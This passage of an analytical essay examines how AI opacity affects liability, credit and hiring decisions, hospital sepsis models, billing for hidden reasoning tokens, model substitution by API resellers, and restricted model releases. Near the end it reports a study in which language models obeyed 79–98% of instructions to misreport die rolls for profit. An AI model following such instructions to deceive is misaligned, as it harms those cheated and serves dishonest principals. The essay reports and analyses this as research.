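The discovery did not oblige any particular party to act. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* notes that an independent publication sets no deadline for a manufacturer or a hospital to respond. Epic later replaced the model with a version that is much better at ranking patients by risk, but *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* reports that only 13–26% of the new version's alerts are correct. Sepsis is uncommon even in hospitals, so a fairly good model can still produce mostly false alarms.

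In the EU, a patient harmed by such a tool will soon find it easier to sue. The new Product Liability Directive covers software, AI included, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in three ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in a form people can understand.
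- If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut this.

Statistics can show, without anyone reading the model, that a defect likely caused an error. Of every 100 patients with sepsis, the old Epic model missed 67. Suppose a sound model would have missed 30, all of them among those 67. The defect then accounts for 37 of the 67 misses, or 55%, so it more likely than not caused any given one. If a sound model would have missed 40, the defect accounts for only 27 of the 67, or 40%, and the patient may lose. The outcome would depend on which benchmark the court accepts, and on whether it accepts this kind of reasoning at all. Chesterman notes that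 courts generally expect proof about the individual case and distrust forecasts drawn from a larger group.

The patient would also have to show that an alert would have made a difference. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. A manufacturer could argue that staff would have ignored an alert in this case too, and the patient could reply that they had learned to ignore alerts because of the model's false alarms.

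These rules don't help the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Patients may also face several defendants who blame one another. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability, the treating doctor's responsibility, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations, and finds all four poorly specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, yet it remained unclear who answered for 12 missed cases. In October 2026 the American Medical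 Association proposed dividing liability among doctors, developers and health systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the principle as making each party accountable for its own part. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association also targeted vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms that shift the cost of claims from one party to another. A hospital that has signed such a clause may have to pay for faults in a model it could not examine.

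### Specific reasons under American law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an applicant to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, so it doesn't depend on whether the process was fully automated or high-risk.

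In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, issued a circular stating that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. Circulars are guidance, which is easy to revoke, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in one day in May 2025. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on guidance.

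The American rule is weak because very little counts as a reason. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without saying how it affected the decision, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the toy example, the bank could write "income". The applicant would assume that she earned too little and try to earn more, which would worsen her score. The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the main reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different reasons.

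Job applicants in the United States have no comparable right to reasons, so they have to build a case from what they can observe themselves. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and none hired him. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. He couldn't see how the software worked, but one rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. A federal court in California treated this as support for his allegation that software had made the decision.

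In *Mobley v. Workday*, Mobley sued the software's developer and not the employers that used it. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. But if claimants can sue developers, they can demand evidence from the company that has it, instead of from an employer that may never have seen it.

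### Three kinds of harm to public decisions

The stakes are different when a court or public authority makes the decision. Chesterman argues that opacity can lead to decisions that are inferior, because nobody can scrutinise and improve them; impermissible, because opacity hides a reliance on race, sex or another forbidden ground; or illegitimate, because the public is entitled to the reasoning as well as the result.

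Decisions that nobody can explain are easiest to accept when they produce good results. Regulators approve medicines that succeed in trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. But opacity can conceal incompetence or cheating. Volkswagen wrote software that made its cars look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road, and Uber built a version of its app that identified likely regulators and kept evidence from them.

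A decision can be impermissible even if it is accurate. Neither a judge nor a machine may give members of one race longer sentences because statistics suggest that they reoffend more often. A machine can learn to discriminate in this way without anyone intending it. Amazon shut down a system for screening job applications after its programmers found that it had learned to mark women down.

Chesterman's main example of an illegitimate decision is the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, citing a score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the software had calculated the score, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis appealed, partly because the software took his sex into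 account. The appeal court replied that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that it had affected his sentence. But the court also acknowledged that, because the method was secret, it was unclear how the software used sex. Loomis therefore lost partly because he lacked evidence that only the software's maker had.

The categories are useful because they call for different remedies. Outside testing can expose inferior decisions, as it did with the sepsis model. It can also expose many impermissible ones if investigators can rerun the system with the person's sex or race changed. Testing would not have resolved Loomis's complaint, because he was entitled to know and dispute the grounds for his sentence even if the score was right.

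But Loomis's case is weak evidence against neural networks. The COMPAS score for violent reoffending comes from an equation, short enough to print on one page, that weighs a person's history of violence and noncompliance against their age, age at first arrest and education. Loomis could not see how his score was calculated because the company kept the method secret, and a court can order disclosure. For systems that are opaque even to their makers, Chesterman sees three options: find new forms of explanation, accept that nobody can explain some decisions, or keep machines out of those decisions.

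Some governments require disclosure by law. A 2016 French law entitles people to the rules behind an algorithmic decision that an administrative body makes about them. A later decree added the right to see the parameters and their weighting in intelligible form. A scorecard can meet that requirement, but even a complete list of a neural network's weights isn't intelligible. Such rights also depend on people asking for the information, and someone who doesn't know what a system did may see no reason to ask.

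Chesterman thinks ordinary administrative law may be more effective. If an official has a legal duty to give reasons but can't give them because the system used is opaque, a court can strike the decision down. The citizen doesn't need to find out what the system did, because the failure to give reasons is itself the legal fault.

### The comparison with human judgement

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold machines to a double standard. A judge does not have to explain a sentence by describing the neural activity behind it. People explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, often inaccurately, and the law accepts this. Zerilli and colleagues held that machine decisions require only the same practical kind of explanation.

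Legal systems tolerate some opaque human decisions. Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, as Chesterman acknowledges. Investigators can also test a hiring program repeatedly, which may reveal a preference for men that a human employer wouldn't admit or even notice.

These are good arguments against requiring a neuron-level explanation for every refusal, but they don't show that an opaque model is as accountable as a loan officer. Juries are subject to other controls, including a judge who guides them and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. A loan officer can be called to testify and asked follow-up questions. Repeated testing requires access to the program, which Loomis didn't have and loan applicants don't have.

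When people give a reason for a decision, others can also hold them to it in later cases. A loan officer who says "I refused her because of her debts" can be asked why the next applicant, with larger debts, got a loan. Machine explanations could work the same way if companies had to keep them and treat like cases alike. Language models that write their own reasons currently fail to do this, as Claude Sonnet 4 showed when it treated identical finances inconsistently.

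### Making someone justify the choice of system

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that whoever chose a system must have had grounds for judging it fit for its purpose. Kroll wants the law to demand those grounds: the assumptions, the design choices, the tests and the evidence that they were adequate. A company that had none committed malpractice. Like companies, doctors can't foresee every outcome, but the law still holds them to a standard of care.

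Kroll also doubts that the remedy is an individual right to explanation, because people learn little from it about their own case and nothing about how the system treats whole groups. For example, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. The lender could accurately tell an applicant that her clothes counted against her, but a proper review before launch would have ruled the model out, because dressing well doesn't make anyone creditworthy.

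The sepsis model supports much of this. Its makers had grounds for thinking it fit for use, because its reported accuracy was 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers tested it and got 0.63. They didn't need to interpret the model, and they learned more about its value from the test than they could have from an explanation of any single alert. The toy loan network would fail the same kind of review, since anyone who plotted its scores against income would see them fall above 17,500 euros and ask why.

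The argument is less convincing in two situations. The first is when an injured patient has to prove what happened to them, because a justification for using a system doesn't establish that. The second is when a product is built on a general-purpose model, because it may be hard to find anyone who had good grounds for judging the model fit for the task. The developer of a language model never decided that it was fit to assess loans and may have forbidden that use. The bank did decide, but perhaps based on a demonstration and a vendor's assurance. Kroll would answer that the bank is at fault for this, which is fair, but that gives the applicant someone to blame without explaining the loan decision.

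Courts have dealt with opaque decisions before by shifting the burden of proof. In 1989, in a case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, the Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women showed that they earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. The women didn't have to work out how the people running the system had set anyone's pay. The same approach could work for a bank's neural network, but a single applicant knows only that she was refused, and the bank holds the figures for everyone else.

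## Which organisations can benefit from systems they cannot check

The bank holds all the figures about its own loan decisions, but it was itself at a disadvantage when it bought the scoring network. The software company knew how it had trained the network and where the network had failed in testing. The bank probably saw a demonstration and an accuracy figure, and neither shows how accurate the network will be for the bank's own customers.

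### How bad systems can drive out good ones

The economist George Akerlof analysed this kind of market in 1970, with used cars as the example. Sellers know which cars are faulty ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too low and don't sell. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers lower their offers, and more good cars leave the market.

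The market for loan-scoring systems could fail in the same way. Suppose a good system is worth 100,000 euros to a bank and costs its developer 70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth 20,000 and costs 10,000. If half the systems on sale are bad and the bank can't tell which, it will pay at most 0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 60,000 euros. That doesn't cover the cost of a good system, so developers of good systems leave the market. The bank then knows that every system still on sale is bad and offers no more than 20,000. No good system is sold, even though a sale at 85,000 euros would have benefited both the bank and the developer.

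An unreliable label can be enough to prevent this. Say that every good system gets a good accuracy label from public tests, and that half the bad ones do too, because they do well on the test data but badly on real customers. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a good label is a good system:

P(good | good label) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 67%

Of 100 systems, 50 good ones and 25 bad ones carry the label. A labelled system therefore has a 67% chance of being good, compared with 50% without the label scheme. The bank will now pay up to about 73,000 euros, which is enough to keep the good developers in business. If 90% of the bad systems could get the label, the chance would be only 53%. The bank would pay about 62,000 euros, and the good developers would still leave.

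In theory, developers could solve the problem without a regulator. The best developer publishes proof of its quality, buyers assume the worst about those that publish nothing, the second best then has a reason to publish too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling, and it requires that buyers can verify quality and that disclosure costs nothing. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains that unravelling often stops partway because sellers publish their flattering results and delay or hide the rest. Disclosure rules have helped in simpler markets. For example, restaurants became cleaner when customers could easily see their hygiene grades. But public ratings of health care also led some providers to select their patients, which improves ratings without improving care.

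A market for lemons can also form around scorecards, since a vendor can sell a bad one. But a loan officer could read the scorecard and notice a rule that makes no sense for the bank's customers. To find a similar problem in a neural network, the bank has to test it, which requires enough records of its own.

### An experiment with 330 buyers

Erlei and colleagues also studied how people choose in such a market. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture showed skin cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents. The systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

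The experiment assumed that good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A third of the bad systems still displayed a high accuracy score. Six groups of 50 people were each shown ten systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. They saw either only the systems' names or their accuracy scores as well. A seventh group, of 30 people, was shown nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

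The table applies Bayes' rule to these figures.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Right answers from a system picked at random | Right answers from a system with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 67.5% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 22.5% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% right by themselves. Someone who knew the odds should therefore have delegated when three systems were bad, however much information they had. With six bad systems, delegating made sense only if the scores were visible, and with nine it made sense only with full information.

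Participants who saw only names delegated less when bad systems were more common, but not by nearly enough. They still delegated too often when bad systems were common, and too rarely when bad systems were rare. Although they learned whether each answer was right, their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over 30 rounds.

Seeing the scores didn't change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid bad systems. They got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten decisions when three systems were bad, and about 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. With full information, people got about three more answers right in every ten than when they saw only names.

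Even so, the fully informed group delegated only 57.7% of its decisions. These participants could see which system was right 90% of the time, yet they answered the rest themselves, which cost them an average of 147 coins each, the value of about five right answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest, without testing these explanations, that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI for reasons that the labels didn't address. They also mention risk aversion, but across the whole experiment, people's stated attitude to risk did not predict how often they delegated. People who said they knew a task well delegated less, which fits overconfidence but doesn't establish it.

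The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. Prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated, so no good developer could leave the market. The experiment also exaggerates the harm from a wrong choice, because its bad systems were worse than a coin toss and few real products are. The finding about partial information is still encouraging for regulators, since a single correct number helped people without an explanation of how the systems worked. But the number has to be correct, and outside researchers measured a much lower accuracy for the sepsis model in the previous section than its makers had reported.

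### Paying for text that customers never see

Customers of closed language models also can't fully check what they received, even after they have paid. Developers charge by the token, including those in the chain of thought. Several developers show at most a summary of the chain of thought, partly to stop competitors from copying their models. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) quotes documentation from OpenAI and Google confirming that customers pay for the hidden tokens.

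The hidden part is usually much longer than the answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI models. One of the models near the lower end of that range, o3, then cost $40 per million tokens. At that price, a 300-token answer with 7,500 hidden tokens would have cost about 31 cents, 30 of them for text the customer never saw. If the provider had overstated the hidden tokens by 30%, the bill would have been 9 cents higher. Nobody would notice that on one request, but large customers make millions of requests. Wang and colleagues cite a single o3 benchmark run that cost $66,772, and the same overstatement would have added more than $12,000 to that bill.

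These sums show what a dishonest provider could gain, and they are not evidence that any provider pads its bills. The difficulty is that an honest provider can't prove its honesty either. Researchers have proposed two main kinds of check:

- An outside auditor could verify the count. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to all the hidden tokens. The auditor then examines a sample, to see whether it belongs to the committed record and has anything to do with the answer. In tests this caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but it works only if the provider agrees to take part.
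- Customers could estimate the count. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. In one setting, its prediction was within 33% of the true number about 64% of the time. That is too rough to expose a small overcharge on a single request, and the provider has to supply the training data.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, conclude that no check can guarantee honest billing if its evidence comes from the provider, and that customers need verification the provider doesn't control. Better interpretability would hardly help customers check their bills. People can pay for electricity without understanding power stations because someone other than the power company has approved their meters, but language model customers have no such meter.

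### Whether the advertised model answered

Many businesses buy access to AI models through intermediaries, which offer models from several developers under one account. An intermediary could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer asked for, and the customer can seldom tell from a single answer.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ten commercial intermediaries and to the developers' official services. They trained a classifier to recognise each model by features such as its accuracy and the structure of its reasoning. The classifier attributed 97% of the official GPT-5 answers to GPT-5. Among the nine intermediaries that offered GPT-5, the share was 89% or more for five, and 71%, 48%, 35% and 13% for the other four. Lin and colleagues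 also compared the bills for another model with each intermediary's own prices. Eight of the ten charged the right amount, one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much.

Unofficial resellers look worse. They serve people who can't afford the official price or who live where the developer doesn't sell, which for OpenAI includes China, Russia and Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 models from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test. On questions from American medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who used one of these resellers to test Gemini on medical questions would have unknowingly published a badly wrong result.

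Zhang and colleagues call this evidence of substitution, not proof, because software that identifies a model from its answers can make mistakes. When they tested the software on models whose identities they knew, it was right 96% of the time. They also found that an ordinary benchmark can miss a swap. One reseller's version of GPT-4o mini behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B score almost the same on a set of graduate-level science questions (44.6% and 42.9%), but differ more on a harder mathematics test (14.4% and 3.3%).

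Answers can also differ for innocent reasons, so a test that flags every difference would cast suspicion on many honest companies. Providers often round the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) so that a model runs more cheaply, and they use different software. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared 15 pairs of providers that served the same model, and could tell the providers apart in 14 pairs by asking for random numbers and strings, which each system produces with its own slight biases. The paper attributes these differences to quantisation and software.

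*API-TAIL* (October 2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The researchers run their own copy of the advertised model and use it to calculate how improbable each of the provider's answers is. An honest provider's settings make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, and the method corrects for that. Answers from a different model still show up as isolated outliers. In 13 of the 16 situations tested, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that used a different model for one request in ten. Each test took 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. The method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7% of the time. In one of the other three situations, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model, it detected nothing.

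The method needs the model's weights, so nobody outside Anthropic can use it on Claude. For closed models, customers can compare a reseller's answers with those from the official service, as Zhang and colleagues did with Gemini. Customers can also check whether the official service's own answers have changed over time, but they have nothing independent to compare them with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using reasoning summaries as evidence, because customers usually see only a fixed interface and can check only afterwards.

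### Who can do their own testing

A customer who knows that a service delivers the right model still has to test it on their own cases to find out whether it suits the job, and many organisations don't. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and most of these got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system.

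That pattern suggests that money and staff matter more than opacity, at least for basic tests. To measure accuracy, a hospital needs only the model's predictions and its own records of what happened to the patients.

A hospital's size also affects what it can check, because small hospitals see fewer cases. A hospital with 1,500 inpatient stays a year would see about 99 cases of sepsis if it occurred in 6.6% of stays, as in the evaluation of the sepsis model. If the model caught 33 of these, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true detection rate was between about 24% and 43%. One year of records would therefore be enough to show that the model misses most cases. But for a condition that affects one stay in 1,000, the hospital would see one or two cases a year and learn almost nothing in a decade. Testing for bias is difficult for the same reason. If a minority makes up 5% of the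 patients, the hospital will see about five of its members with sepsis each year. Small hospitals could get round this by pooling their results, but they would need a common format and someone to run the scheme.

Small firms are in a similar position, although the checks are cheap. Gao and colleagues' test cost less than a dollar per provider, and they published the software. *API-TAIL* is also cheap to run, but one of the models it covers has 31 billion weights, which take up 62 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. A firm would need a specialised chip and an employee who understands the statistics. A dental practice that wants a chatbot to answer patients' emails is unlikely to have either. It could still try the chatbot on 100 old emails. If none of the answers were wrong, the rule of three would put the error rate at no more than 3%, which may be good enough for appointments but not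 for advice about medication.

A large bank can go much further. Barclays employs quantitative analysts who have developed a method for monitoring AI with interpretability techniques, and two of them discussed it in October 2026 in a podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). Having such a method doesn't prove that a bank's models are safe. Most interpretability methods also require access to a model's weights, but a bank with such staff can choose an open-weight model, run it on its own computers and investigate when something looks wrong, while a small lender that buys the same model as a service has to ask its supplier about the problem.

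This is one of the few places where opacity itself, and not only money, gives large organisations an advantage. Few people have the expertise to read a model, and large organisations can more easily afford to hire them. The small lender wouldn't need these specialists if a model were as easy to read as a scorecard.

### When doctors cannot interpret an accurate tool

An organisation that refuses to use a model because it can't check it may leave patients worse off. The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients get a benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than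 about whether their doctor knows why.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate tool helps patients only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a tool they don't understand. They may also be right to want reasons. A pathologist who uses a tool to find suspicious areas in an image, and then judges those areas personally, may care more about why the tool picked an area than about how often it is right. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that preferring accurate black boxes could also be a lethal prejudice.

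Who is right depends partly on how often doctors follow each tool. If 100 patients have tumours, doctors working alone might find 80 of them, an opaque tool 95 and a readable tool 90. If doctors follow the readable tool in 90% of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, they will find 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89 tumours. If they follow the opaque tool in a share u of cases, they will find 80 + 15u, so the opaque tool is better only if u is above 60%. Because nobody can tell which tool is better from accuracy alone, Hatherley and colleagues insist on looking at what happens to patients.

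The evidence on how well doctors use AI advice is mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's output was certain, but failed to adjust their views properly when it was uncertain. In another study they cite, endoscopists sensibly combined the AI's advice with their own judgement. Doctors may need to know how far to trust a particular output, which they could learn from a well-tested confidence figure, but neither result shows that they need to see inside the model.

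Hatherley and colleagues don't think post-hoc explanations solve the problem. If a program highlights the part of a breast scan that most influenced its result, a doctor who disagrees with the result still doesn't know why it should be believed. Their argument therefore favours models that are readable from the start, although these may be less accurate on scans.

The comparison with aspirin also has a weakness, because a tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, whereas a model can fail when the patients, scanners or record-keeping differ. The trial that justified a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence in the next. London's argument is convincing for a hospital that has tested the model on its own patients and keeps testing it, but many of the hospitals in the 2023 survey had not tested their models on their own patients at all.

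### Models that only selected organisations may use

Some organisations can't choose whether to use a system, because the developer won't sell it to them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations it chose so that they could secure their software. They could look for flaws with a tool that their attackers and smaller competitors didn't have.

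People could dispute whether the model was dangerous enough to justify this. Outsiders couldn't test the model themselves, so they had to judge from public evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed that evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but couldn't establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

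The original restriction did not last long. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is a form of model substitution, though Anthropic disclosed it. A security consultant whose legitimate request triggers the safeguards gets a worse answer than the advertised model could give.

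Most of the case for restricting a model that finds and exploits security flaws would remain even if researchers understood the model perfectly. Its abilities are useful to both defenders and attackers, and understanding how it works wouldn't reveal who is using it. A developer has to check identities to tell a hospital's security team from a criminal gang.

Opacity does make the restriction less precise. If developers could reliably remove one ability without affecting the others, they could sell a safe version to everybody. Current methods often seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it, as Shone and Dunlap found. Developers also can't prove that a safeguard will withstand every attempt to get round it, so they have a reason to block more than they need to.

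Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of 100,000 requests about computer security are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones will stop 950 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones. If a better understanding of the model allowed developers to cut the share of legitimate requests blocked to 0.5%, the filter would stop only 495 of them, 4,455 fewer. Customers with special access avoid these mistaken blocks because the developer has already decided to trust them, so the blocks affect legitimate users without that access.

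The timing of the two releases fits both explanations. Fable 5 reached the public once Anthropic had safeguards it was willing to rely on, which suggests that doubts about control partly caused the delay. But the delay also gave the selected organisations two months to repair their software, which would have been worth doing even if the model had been fully transparent.

Restrictions on access by country are much less clearly connected with opacity. Developers give legal and security reasons for them, which would apply equally to a model that everyone could understand. Opacity becomes a problem when researchers in restricted countries turn to unofficial resellers. They pay for a model whose identity they can't confirm, so they may lose access to the real one without finding out.

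## Who gains when a system stays opaque

Researchers who buy from unofficial resellers lose from opacity, but other people gain from it. Some gain from secrecy, where a company hides a system it understands. Others gain from technical opacity, where nobody can explain the system, including its owner. To tell which one a gain depends on, we can ask whether it would remain if the owner understood the system completely but could still keep quiet about it. If it would, the gain comes from secrecy; otherwise, it comes from technical opacity.

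People often confuse keeping a system secret with the system being hard to understand. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016), defines a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other. This definition fits both the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, a one-page equation that its maker kept secret, and Moonshot AI's language model, whose weights anyone may download.

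### Protection from competitors and from scrutiny

Pasquale argues more broadly that companies gain power by examining other people while keeping their own methods secret. Secrecy protects them from both competitors and critics, because a document that would help a rival copy a credit score would also help a rejected applicant contest it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria refused to explain a customer's rating, saying it was protecting trade secrets. That may be true, but the refusal also let it avoid defending the rating.

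An owner that fears only its rivals should agree to show the information in confidence to someone who can't compete with it, so asking for this is one way to test its motive. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that the disputed information must go to an authority or a court.

In a more recent example, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the assessment because it might help other developers. Anthropic did share the evidence with METR, which is consistent with a worry about competitors. But the cuts also kept other experts from challenging the conclusions, which protected Anthropic from scrutiny whether or not it wanted that. Anthropic would have had the same reason to cut the evidence if it had understood its models perfectly, so it gained from secrecy rather than from the opacity of the models.

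Technical opacity can protect a neural network's owner even after a court orders disclosure, which would end the protection that secrecy gives an equation. A lawyer who received all the network's weights would still need experts to interpret them, and the experts might fail. But opacity is a poor legal defence. American lenders, for example, must give applicants specific reasons for denying them credit, whatever kind of model they use.

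### Getting a machine to cheat without asking it to

A person may also gain from being able to deny asking for what a system did. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned 1 US cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

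The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. The second, with 801 people, let them choose whether to use the machine. Among those who used it, the results were almost the same.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | State what to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
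| A machine trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of examples: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could be vaguer with the machine, but they were no more likely to choose the machine when it allowed this. About half chose it in every case, though Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when it took examples or goals. The 15% figure may overstate how much people cheated, since six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating. But the main results held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead.

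Technical opacity can't explain this, because the machines were easy to predict. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine would do after each set of examples, the most common answers were right. The participants apparently wanted to avoid spelling out the lie. A bank manager who tells a developer to "maximise profit" gets the same benefit if the resulting model overcharges immigrants. Technical opacity could then make the manager harder to catch, because investigators can't tell from a network's weights what anyone intended and so depend on the written instructions and the choice of training data.

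People had less deniability when they gave instructions in ordinary language, or made less use of it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human and machine agents, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. The study found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But about half the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by obeying. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98%. Adding an explicit ban to each instruction was the most effective countermeasure. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. In any case, the gain to a cheat comes from automation, since an obedient agent would be just as useful if everyone could read its weights.

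### Discrimination that causes less outrage

Even if discrimination comes to light, a company may suffer less when software made the decision. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring and found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. More than 3,900 people in Canada, Norway and the United States took part, according to the blog post *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Bigman and colleagues attribute the difference to people's belief that a machine lacks the motivation to be prejudiced.

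Participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. Bigman and colleagues report that companies got less praise when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. A company with a good record therefore has less to gain from crediting its software than from crediting its employees.

The evidence conflicts on whether people attribute worse motives to humans or to algorithms, so a company can't count on a milder reaction when an algorithm makes the decision. The book *How Humans Judge Machines* also found that people judge humans more harshly than machines in scenarios involving unfairness, mostly because of the intentions they attribute to the humans. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which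 people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival teams.

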